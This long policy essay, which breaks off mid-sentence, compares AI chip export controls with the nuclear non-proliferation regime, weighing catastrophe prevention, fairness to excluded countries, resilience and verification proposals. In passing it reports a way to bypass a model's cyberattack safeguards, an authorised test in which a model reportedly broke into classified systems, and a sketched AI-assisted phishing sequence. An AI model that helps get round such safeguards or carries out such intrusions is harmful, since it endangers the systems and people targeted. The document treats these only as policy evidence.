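Nuclear weapons can clearly cause a catastrophe, though Waltz would dispute that a few more owners make one more likely. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is partly a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some models without safeguards already outscore experts on tests of virology knowledge, but these scores don't show that a novice could make a virus in a laboratory with a model's help.

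Sastry, Heim, Belfield and their co-authors (2024) give the best general account of why governments can control computing power, comparing it with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. How closely chips resemble uranium in this respect is a technical question, and the answer may change. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes that export controls can buy time but may not contain AI permanently. In his view, who has the models matters less in the long run than who has the other things needed to do harm with them. Those would presumably include the laboratory materials for making a pathogen.

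The claim that no neutral body could control access has some historical support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own and manage dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium for advanced AI than in a national project. But this reflects current politics, which governments could change, and does not prove that shared control is impossible.

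Someone could accept all these facts and still reject the last premise. They might hold, for example, that it is wrong to impose rules on people who had no part in making them, even if the rules keep those people safer. The premise also compares unequal control only with no control. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons restrain everyone equally. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a comment to BIS from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development, which could bind the countries with the most chips as well as the others. To justify unequal control, its defenders must show that equal restraint is unavailable or would work worse.

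### Preventing catastrophe and keeping a lead

Governments that control chips usually want both to prevent a catastrophe and to stay ahead of their rivals. BIS intended the Diffusion Rule to stop unauthorised use of model weights and to slow US competitors' development of advanced AI. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* quotes a January 2025 executive order that makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy likewise told BIS, in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, that countries with the most advanced models stood to gain a significant strategic edge.

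These aims support different rules. If an excluded country could guarantee that no chip or model would leak from its data centres, a government that only wanted to prevent catastrophe would have no reason left to refuse it chips, unless it feared what the country itself would do with them. A government that wanted to stay ahead would still object, because the data centres would narrow its lead however secure they were.

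By this test the Diffusion Rule served both aims. The requirements to account for chips and certify security would have helped to prevent leaks. Security concerns do not as easily explain why a company that met every condition still faced a limit in each country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who support tiers, thought that the rule limiting a company to 7 per cent of its computing power in any one middle-tier country would have done little for national security. The requirement that US companies keep half of their computing power at home could serve either aim, since it preserves a lead but also makes the chips harder for a foreign government to seize. The reported demand that Gulf buyers match their spending at home with investment in the United States has no obvious connection with preventing catastrophe.

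Only the prevention of catastrophe gives excluded countries a reason they could share. A pandemic started by terrorists would kill people in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so an Indonesian government could want strict controls even if they applied to Indonesia. An American lead, by definition, means Indonesia is behind. Some excluded countries may still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, as Portugal probably would, but that preference gives Portugal no reason to want a cap on itself as well as limits on China.

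A defender might reply that the two aims are compatible because a country that is safely ahead can slow down and be careful. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to win a monopoly, and they fear that officials afraid of falling behind would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology. They discuss non-proliferation and competition in separate chapters, and they hope that China will guard its own chips as carefully as the United States does. Even so, their example of smuggling is of chips diverted from Singapore to China, a rival rather than a terrorist group or a small pariah state.

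The same tools can serve either purpose. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the policy's aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to develop its own.

A government's safety reason for restricting access does not always justify its choice of whom to exclude. On 12 June 2026 BIS told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, BIS cited a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. An American criminal could exploit that weakness as easily as a foreign criminal could.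 BIS might answer that export law lets it restrict only foreigners' access, which would explain why the order applied only to them but would not justify the distinction on safety grounds.

### A judge in its own cause

Critics object that the United States decides which chips are dangerous and which countries are risky while its own companies profit from some of these decisions. Nye acknowledged a personal version of this problem in *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, where he warned readers that he had been responsible for much of the policy he was discussing and that this might affect his objectivity.

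The best reply is that a state with a stake in who gets access can still give reasons that others can check, and that some of these reasons appeal even to its enemies. Nye, in *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, calls non-proliferation the oldest area of arms control cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, dating from the founding of the IAEA in the 1950s. Hendrycks and colleagues add that after the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. Neither government had to trust the other's fairness to see that it would be worse off if terrorists got the material. However, both governments already had nuclear weapons, so their agreement does not show that the excluded states would have accepted the same terms.

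Defenders therefore also suggest ways to make the judge less partial. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want the United States to make clear that a country can move into the favoured group, partly so that the policy does not seem designed to exclude the Global South permanently. But they would not publish exact criteria, because vagueness preserves American bargaining power. That weakens their answer to this objection, since a country cannot check a decision against standards it has not seen.

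*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, accepts that tight limits on access can entrench differences in power. It proposes hardware that could verify claims about how someone has built or used an AI system without exposing sensitive information. A country could then prove that it was keeping to agreed limits, instead of depending on an American official's opinion of it. Whether this would make the arrangement fairer depends on who controls the verification. If only Washington could check the chips or withdraw their authorisation, the hardware would give it more power over other countries. If those countries could also check American data centres, they could test whether the United States was accepting the limits that it asked of them. Nye's maxims require this kind of restraint from the states with nuclear weapons, but neither the Diffusion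 Rule nor its replacement commits the US government to any in developing or using AI.

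## The case that unequal access is unjust

A government can agree with Nye that more nuclear arsenals would make the world more dangerous and still object to a treaty that lets five states keep theirs. Critics' best-known name for this arrangement is "nuclear apartheid", after South Africa's system of racial segregation.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India's delegate V. C. Trivedi coined the phrase "nuclear apartheid" in Geneva about 30 years before Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, used it in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Foreign Policy In Focus, a US website on foreign affairs, mistakenly suggests that Singh may have been the first to apply it to nuclear weapons. Hamidi quotes Trivedi as saying that countries with purely civilian nuclear programmes could live with "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" where their economic development was concerned.

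Trivedi's complaint was narrower than the slogan that came from it. He could accept unequal rights to bombs, but not unequal rights to a technology that poor countries wanted for development. "Apartheid" was also a shrewd choice of word, because it linked racial discrimination with nuclear weapons. The Asian and African governments that met at Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955 had condemned both.

Singh used the term "apartheid" to defend India's nuclear weapons after it tested five devices in May 1998. He asked why India's weapons should be dangerous if those of the five recognised states made them safer, and why deterrence would work in the West but not in India. He wanted either disarmament or equal security for everyone. The treaty separates the five recognised nuclear states from all others, but Singh also counted countries under an ally's nuclear protection as privileged, which in his view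 left out only Africa and southern Asia. He added that India could have managed without openly building weapons if the treaty's members had not extended it indefinitely in 1995, which he thought permanently legitimised the five arsenals.

Singh's questions expose an inconsistency, but the five states could remove it by disarming, without India having to arm. India's tests did not help the other states that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. Hamidi accepts that complaints about the inequality are justified, but thinks governments use the charge of apartheid mainly to gain status. India sought American recognition as a nuclear-weapon state in 2005 and settled for being called a "responsible" one. Pakistan also complains of apartheid while wanting to be recognised as a nuclear-weapon state.

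Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, dismissed the whole complaint as "a cynical rationalization" for acquiring dangerous capabilities. He also argued that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity, so an unfair arrangement that prevents this is good enough. The charge of cynicism fits some governments, but many with no interest in a bomb make the same complaint. His other argument is harder to answer, but it succeeds only if the unequal treaty prevents catastrophe better than a more equal one would.

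### Unequal duties

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, gives a fuller account of the complaint in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. She argues that states can accept an unequal rule if it rests on a principle and not merely on the interests of the powerful. In the NPT, the principle was that the inequality would be temporary, even if its end was distant. States without nuclear weapons thought they were joining what she calls a "transformation regime", which would lead to a disarmed world. They now see a "status quo regime" that manages the existing arsenals for the benefit of their owners.

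Her case is partly about distributive justice, meaning who gets the benefits and who carries the burdens. Some states have nuclear weapons, their allies have a promise of protection, and everyone else must rely on law and other countries' restraint. The rest of her case is about procedural justice, meaning how the rules work. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only voluntarily, and inspectors see a tiny fraction of their facilities. The five have also rejected proposals for a formal system to monitor disarmament.

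The burdens have also grown since 1968. Many arms control experts want states without weapons to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, even for power stations, in exchange for a reliable supply of fuel. The UAE agreed to this permanently in a deal with the United States. Most of the countries that already enrich uranium are rich or powerful, and they will probably continue. Tannenwald writes that to the others this looks like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them". South Korea, a close US ally with no bomb programme, was indignant that Washington refused it both technologies while allowing them to Japan.

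States without nuclear weapons also have little say when suppliers change the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a supplier club, made up of exporting states that agree on what to withhold and from whom. It formed mainly in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with states outside the NPT, as the United States wanted. India opened its civilian facilities to inspection but could keep its weapons and build more. Indian leaders thought this corrected an old injustice. To many NPT members, a country that had refused to join was getting the trade they had given up weapons to obtain. Pakistan asked for the same exemption but did not get it, and it blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, citing the discrimination in India's favour.

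Tannenwald argues that such grievances lead states that support the NPT to refuse stronger inspections or tighter rules on withdrawal. She calls the evidence strong, but much of it is what diplomats say, and a government that simply finds inspections expensive has good reason to call them unfair. She grants that security and economic interests may also play a part. Pakistan's veto is ambiguous in the same way, since a ban on new fissile material would have left it with a smaller stockpile than India's.

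### What Article VI requires

Whether the nuclear-weapon states have broken their promises depends on what they promised. On a narrow reading of Article VI, a state that negotiates in good faith has done its duty even if the talks fail.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, read the duty more broadly, holding unanimously that states must both pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them. Singh claims that all the nuclear-weapon states except India denounced this finding. The finding came in an advisory opinion, which has legal authority but does not bind states as a judgment would. It is also hard to apply in practice, since no state can conclude a negotiation alone. If talks collapse, each government can blame another, and the court set no deadline after which they would all be in breach.

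The nuclear-weapon states insist that they take disarmament seriously. The United States and Russia point to how far they have cut their arsenals since the Cold War. According to Tannenwald, the nuclear powers also argue that the real danger comes from states that break the rules, such as Iran and North Korea, and that disarmament is impossible until the world has solved that problem. This argument makes disarmament wait for non-proliferation. Article VI contains no such condition, and the American delegate in Geneva argued in 1965 that neither should wait for the other.

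The cuts are real, but other decisions suggest that the five intend to keep some weapons indefinitely. Foreign Policy In Focus notes that when the United States ratified New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia that made modest reductions, it also committed to spending $185 billion on nuclear weapons over a decade. Britain and France signed a fifty-year agreement to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles. A government might modernise its weapons only to keep them safe until it can give them up, but fifty years is a long time to plan for that. In 2005 the United States and other nuclear-weapon states also refused to acknowledge any obligation to pursue thirteen steps towards disarmament that they had agreed to in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with good faith on either reading.

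### Five tests for an unequal rule

These disputes suggest five tests of whether an unequal rule is fair to the states it restricts. Those states should have agreed to the rule, and should get something in return. They should know what would earn them better treatment, and be able to do it. The rule should have an end date, or at least promise eventual equality. Someone other than the privileged states should hear complaints.

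| Test | NPT | Diffusion Rule (2025) | Remote-access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, from every member | No; BIS invited public comments | No; BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 |
| Something in return | Civilian technology, a promise to negotiate disarmament, and neighbours' restraint | Chips up to a cap, and more for governments that gave assurances | Access to chips under licence, but no American restraint in exchange |
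| Stated and attainable criteria for moving up | No; the cut-off is a test before 1967 | Partly; assurances could double a cap, but Washington decided who joined the top tier | Partly; a country's export controls and cooperation count when BIS reviews a licence |
| End date or promise of equality | A promise of negotiations, with no date | Neither; annual reviews would have set the limits after 2027 | Neither, although the rule is provisional |
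| A body that hears complaints | Partly; review conferences hear them but need consensus to act | No body independent of the US government | No body independent of the US government |

The NPT's main strength is consent. This matters more than the main strength of the chip rules, which is that countries can move up a tier, because consent can excuse other faults. A state that joined the NPT knew about the 1967 cutoff and decided membership was worth it anyway. Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about consent from undemocratic governments apply here, but even an undemocratic government could stay out, as Pakistan did under military rule. No country had that choice about its chip tier, so the United States has to justify the tiers entirely by their purpose and their terms.

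The NPT also does better on the promise of equality, despite the slow progress on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states have at least promised to negotiate an end to their advantage, whereas BIS planned to preserve America's. It sized the Diffusion Rule's allowances for approved companies from the middle tier to keep their clusters of chips "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what it thought the most advanced models would need. The Diplomat quotes this explanation in a critique of the rule. In practice, though, the gap would have been much narrower than the nuclear one, because a country one generation behind in AI still has very capable models.

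### What the restricted countries said

The European Commission immediately objected to the Diffusion Rule's division of the EU. In a joint statement in January 2025, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, expressed concern about the limits on some member states. They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland was among the member states in the capped middle tier. Switzerland and India were also in that tier, as were Israel and Singapore, which work closely with Washington.

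The Diplomat saw the export rule as the beginning of a "two-tiered world order" and suspected that countries would really be promoted for loyalty. It argued that Israel and Singapore could probably have joined the top tier by aligning firmly with American policy on China, while a country that worked closely with China on AI might have fallen to the bottom. The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone could check this prediction. But if the prediction was right, countries could move up only by giving up an independent foreign policy.

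Malaysia's response to the 2026 rule shows how little say a restricted country had. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, its trade minister was asking Washington for clarification. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

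Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more defiant, but about a slightly different issue. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that US companies make in Malaysia, but would not agree to stop Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). The licence requirement concerns advanced chips going into Malaysia, mostly for data centres, so the rule's main controls do not cover the manufacturing he was defending. He also said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

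Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the Malaysian companies importing the restricted chips so that his officials could track them. Lowyat.NET's *Anwar: Malaysia Won’t Accept US Chip Curbs On Non-American Investments* (2026) adds that Malaysian customs had not yet been able to establish where the alleged re-exports took place. A state under NPT safeguards reports its own nuclear material, but Malaysia had to ask a foreign government which companies within its own borders were importing the chips, and it could not contest the claim that it was a diversion risk. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, did dispute American claims about his country's excess capacity, calling them "misguided and wrong".

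Brazil's government was calmer. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that it was considering whether to challenge the rule or negotiate, but that the rule had caused no significant concern inside the executive. Officials recognised that control over the supply of chips gave Washington great influence. But Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warned that the licences could affect a supercomputer that the federal government planned to buy. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, found the rule understandable as strategy, but thought it limited Brazil's technological sovereignty by giving a foreign power a say over its infrastructure.

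These reactions are better evidence of bargaining power than of fairness. "We will comply" does not mean that Malaysia thinks the rule is legitimate. Its exports to the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit in 2025, give it a strong reason to stay on good terms. Brazil's calm does not mean that its officials think the rule is fair, either.

### A weapon and an economic input

Under the NPT, most states must do without nuclear weapons, while the chip tiers limit something that hospitals, banks and universities use. Trivedi could tolerate unequal rights to bombs but not to the means of development. AI chips are much closer to the second, so by his standard the tiers are worse than the treaty. It is therefore fairer to compare them with the limits on uranium enrichment, which South Korea resented for the same reason, than with the ban on bombs.

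The Diplomat argues that the stakes are higher still, because AI will decide both economic and military power. The economic harm estimated so far is much smaller. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the 2026 rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumed that data centres would suffer six months of disruption and that developers would postpone a quarter of the capacity they were building. For comparison, Malaysia's economy was growing at 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. CIMB's estimate covers only one year, so it gives little indication of what a country would lose if it could not train advanced models for a decade.

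Giving up nuclear weapons can also harm a state more than giving up chips. A state with a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour may be risking its survival, as Ukraine's history suggests, and no amount of economic growth would make up for that. Which inequality is worse therefore depends on the country. Malaysia has built much of its recent growth on data centres and has no apparent need for nuclear weapons, so the chip rules probably harm it more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

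Defenders of the tiers can also argue that a seller has a right to choose its customers, which is not at issue in the NPT. A state that joins the NPT gives up something it might have made for itself, whereas the United States is declining to sell a product of its own industry. Antonelli accepts this point for adversaries, since no country has to hand them its strategic technology. But Brazil is not an adversary, and the rules go well beyond refusing a sale. They cover chips made in Taiwan, restrict whose designs a foreign foundry may turn into chips, and limit what a data centre may do with chips it bought years ago. A seller's right to refuse a customer does not obviously include a right to stop others from selling to that customer.

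## The case that denial is the wrong tool

Some critics of the chip tiers leave fairness aside and argue that refusing to sell chips defeats its own purpose. One group argues on commercial and strategic grounds that the United States would keep its lead better by selling widely. Another thinks that no government can restrict dangerous AI to a few actors for long, and that governments should instead protect the likely targets of attack.

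### Selling widely to keep the lead

John Villasenor made the commercial argument against the Diffusion Rule eight days after BIS published it. In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (Brookings, 2025), he writes that worldwide sales of American chips pay for investment at home, which leads to faster chips and attracts engineers and founders, whose work brings in more sales. He argues that caps would shrink the market and slow this feedback loop. Buyers who could not get enough American chips would look for other suppliers and form closer technology ties with China.

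He also expected the rule to concentrate the remaining supply in a few places. If an approved cloud company used its full 7 per cent in each of India, Brazil and one other large market, it would have only 4 percentage points of its permitted 25 per cent left for nearly 150 other countries. The few approved companies would have a strong motive to lobby for rules that protected their position.

Nvidia made similar claims more angrily. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would squander America's technological advantage. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake, since it earned more from selling chips abroad than at home and got 17 per cent of its revenue from China, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to loosen limits on sales to China, according to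 NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Finkle could still be right, but his statement includes no evidence of how foreign buyers would respond.

In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Commerce Department said it was dropping the rule because the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made a similar point to the Senate a week earlier. According to ABC News, he said the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for the AI they wanted.

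The department did not claim that buyers would turn to China, but on the same day BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative. It was trying to keep foreign customers both by lifting the caps and by making the competing product less attractive.

### Whether buyers would leave

The argument from market share depends on buyers having another supplier. Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS analysis, doubted in early 2025 that China could supply them soon, because Huawei was one to two generations behind and China would need most of its chips at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* warned that American policy was relying on this shortage to keep Chinese chipmakers from competing abroad, and that Chinese factories might end it.

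Harithas expected the caps to help American companies in the short run. A Malaysian developer with a new data centre and large loans could not afford to leave the building empty while waiting for US approval, so it would probably lease the space to an American cloud company that already had it. Switching providers would then be expensive for customers, because they would have to move their data, retrain staff and rebuild their software.

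Harithas worried more about the long run. Capped countries might work together on chips and software good enough for ordinary uses, to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing. They might also adopt openly published models, many of them Chinese. They would have more reason to do so as chips improved, because a fixed cap would fall further behind what uncapped countries could buy. He calculated that a cap worth 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

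He thought the tiers would hold as long as complying cost less than switching, other suppliers' products remained too inefficient, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected. He also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. He was wrong about that, but his three conditions do not depend on who is president.

Villasenor's feedback loop is weak if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because a cap on Malaysia would then change who gets the chips but have little effect on what Nvidia earns. In November 2026, Nvidia reported a 103 per cent rise in quarterly revenue, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The United States never enforced the caps, so this growth does not show that they would have been harmless. But it does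 make it hard to argue that the controls on China have left Nvidia short of money for research.

### Defending where the harm would happen

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to denial for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will probably resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, more than an uncontrollable superintelligence. They contrast two responses to AI's dangers. Non-proliferation limits how many people or states can obtain a powerful capability, for example through export controls, licences or bans on publishing model weights. Resilience is a society's capacity to deal with harm, which governments can build by strengthening defences where harm would occur.

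An attacker might use AI to collect public facts about an employee, write an email that tricks them into revealing a password, and then exploit that password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so a model strict enough to stop the fraud would also refuse a lot of honest work. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training help whichever model the attacker uses, if any.

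Narayanan and Kapoor think AI non-proliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. This lets more people train a given model, so a government has to watch more of them, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To delay access longer, a government would have to restrict published weights and paid access to capable models. They ask supporters of denial how far they would take such restrictions.

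They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That claim is too strong for training the most capable models, which takes large numbers of advanced chips, but it is more convincing for running a model whose weights are already circulating.

Their view of chip controls has softened, or at least become more specific. In 2025 they listed hardware export controls among the non-proliferation policies that governments should reject. In 2026 they called US chip controls "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely use to keep a lead in innovation. They still think such controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading widely, which Hendrycks and colleagues dispute.

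### Concentrated power and single points of failure

Denial would have drawbacks even if it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would reduce competition and give only researchers inside a few companies the deep access to the best models that safety research needs. Large companies and governments, rather than users and small developers, would decide how people may use AI.

They also object on grounds of moral legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count some beliefs about catastrophic AI risk among these. Their principle is about a state and its own citizens, but if it were applied to chip tiers, Washington would have to give Malaysia or Brazil reasons that they could not reasonably reject.

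Concentration can also turn one failure into many, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a model can exploit the thousands of applications that may depend on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on denial has few other protections if someone steals a model's weights or discovers a much cheaper way to train one.

A milder failure of this kind followed BIS's June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users (Hale 2026, *'Way out of line'*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost the access that Anthropic had promised it for defensive work, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Security experts urged Washington to lift the ban (Poireault 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). After two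 weeks, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The loss was partial, because some defenders could still use an earlier version, Mythos Preview, but one government's order had taken a useful tool away from defenders in other countries.

The two groups of critics differ here. Villasenor and Nvidia want the world to keep buying American technology. If it does, many countries will depend on a few American suppliers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentration would apply to that outcome too.

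### What defenders gained from a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more.

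These are the company's own figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) complains that Anthropic has not released the details, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

The same skill would be dangerous in an attacker's hands. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that the general who leads the National Security Agency had told him about an authorised test in which Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out that the agency has issued no statement confirming this, so the account remains second-hand.

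Finding flaws was much quicker than fixing them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, and the Cloud Security Alliance counts only 97 confirmed fixes, or about 6 per cent. More fixes may have been under way, since the project was less than two months old. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, according to IBTimes UK. Much of the difference may be because Mozilla has paid engineers, while volunteers maintain many open-source projects.

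Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic restricted the model, so a short period of denial can help to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and call the project important but insufficient. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, but the best-known partners were companies such as Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase. If other developers are only months behind, a head start is of limited use to a hospital that takes a year to update its software.

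### When defences come too late

The problem of timing is worse if Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory is right. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, because organisations must change how they work before they can benefit from it. They acknowledge that an attacker does not face this delay, but a hospital trying to defend itself often does. They also concede that the US government has so far done little to build the resilience that would replace denial, and that it has trouble coordinating the many agencies involved.

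AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It forecasts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years, which would leave little time even for well-funded defences. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, also rejects the idea that AI is normal, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right to oppose restrictions for that very reason, since slowing defenders down would be especially dangerous. Yet it also says the West should keep control of the technology, which would be harder if powerful models were widely available.

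Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend spreading AI cautiously and being ready to change course.

The case against denial is harder to make for engineered pathogens than for software. A company can send a security update to millions of computers in a day, but developing and producing a vaccine takes months. This delay supports Hendrycks and colleagues' case for restricting AI that could help to design pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They therefore want governments to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology products and to track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

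But screening is a form of denial, because it withholds a physical input from people who might misuse it. So for pathogens, the two sides disagree mainly about which input to restrict. Few people need the materials for making a virus, while many industries need AI chips, so screening would burden far fewer people than chip limits. But screening could fail if an attacker finds just one supplier that does not screen. AI might also replace some of the practical skill that an attacker now needs.

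### What each branch predicts

| Prediction | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Commercial:** restricted buyers turn to other suppliers | Data centres in countries that need licences install more Chinese chips than similar centres elsewhere | They wait for licences or lease their space to American cloud companies |
| **Commercial:** lost sales weaken American chipmakers | Their revenue and research spending fall behind those of foreign rivals after controls tighten | They sell the same chips to other customers at similar prices |
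| **Resilience:** denial delays the spread of capabilities by months at most | Widely available models keep catching up with the best closed models within months | The gap grows to years |
| **Resilience:** concentration makes failures larger | One flaw, theft or government order affects many users at once | Users switch to another model with little loss |
| **Resilience:** better defences limit the harm as capabilities spread | Well-defended organisations suffer little even when attackers have strong models | Damage rises sharply despite well-funded defences |

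Either argument could be right without the other. Countries might keep buying American chips under tight limits, which would count against Villasenor, while dangerous capabilities spread anyway through published models, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so it can't be used to test the commercial predictions. The licences that Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries have needed since November 2026 are a better test, but data centres take years to plan and build, so any move to Chinese chips may also take years to appear.

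## Proposals to trade access for restraint

Nye defended unequal access by pointing to the dangers it prevents. Some writers think states should also get something in return for accepting limits. The United States made two offers of this kind with nuclear technology before the NPT, and several recent proposals would do something similar with AI chips.

### The Baruch Plan and Atoms for Peace

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would also promote peaceful uses. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. No government could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused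 to give up its veto, and by 1948 the talks had stalled. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, so it might have rejected a better offer too.

Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the UN on 8 December 1953, left existing arsenals alone, whereas the Baruch Plan would eventually have put every state under the same rules. He proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) credits the speech with laying the foundation for later nuclear law and institutions. The agency was founded in 1957 as the IAEA. It helps members with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use its help for military purposes.

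Inspections expanded more slowly than access to nuclear technology. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Governments did not agree on a model for broader inspections until 13 years after the IAEA was founded. By then, several countries had received reactors and training, which some used to pursue weapons.

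### An NPT for AI chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants to copy this arrangement for the most advanced AI. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether members followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Members of a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. Article III of the NPT similarly lets members supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under IAEA safeguards.

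Only a few states would have to join at the start. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea host the companies that dominate chipmaking, and many steps each depend on a single company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Other countries would join to keep buying chips. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, because of US-China rivalry, China's objections to the export controls and fears of Chinese espionage.

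A member would have to regulate its largest AI projects, currently those that use more than about 10^26 operations to train a model. Over time, its companies might have to assess risks before training, let independent experts test their models and protect them from theft. The member would also track its chips and let the agency monitor its data centres, remotely at first and perhaps later through visits. In return, its companies could buy advanced chips in bulk. The member would also have some assurance that other members were not using weaker rules to attract AI companies.

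Belfield would tighten control over the chips in four stages:

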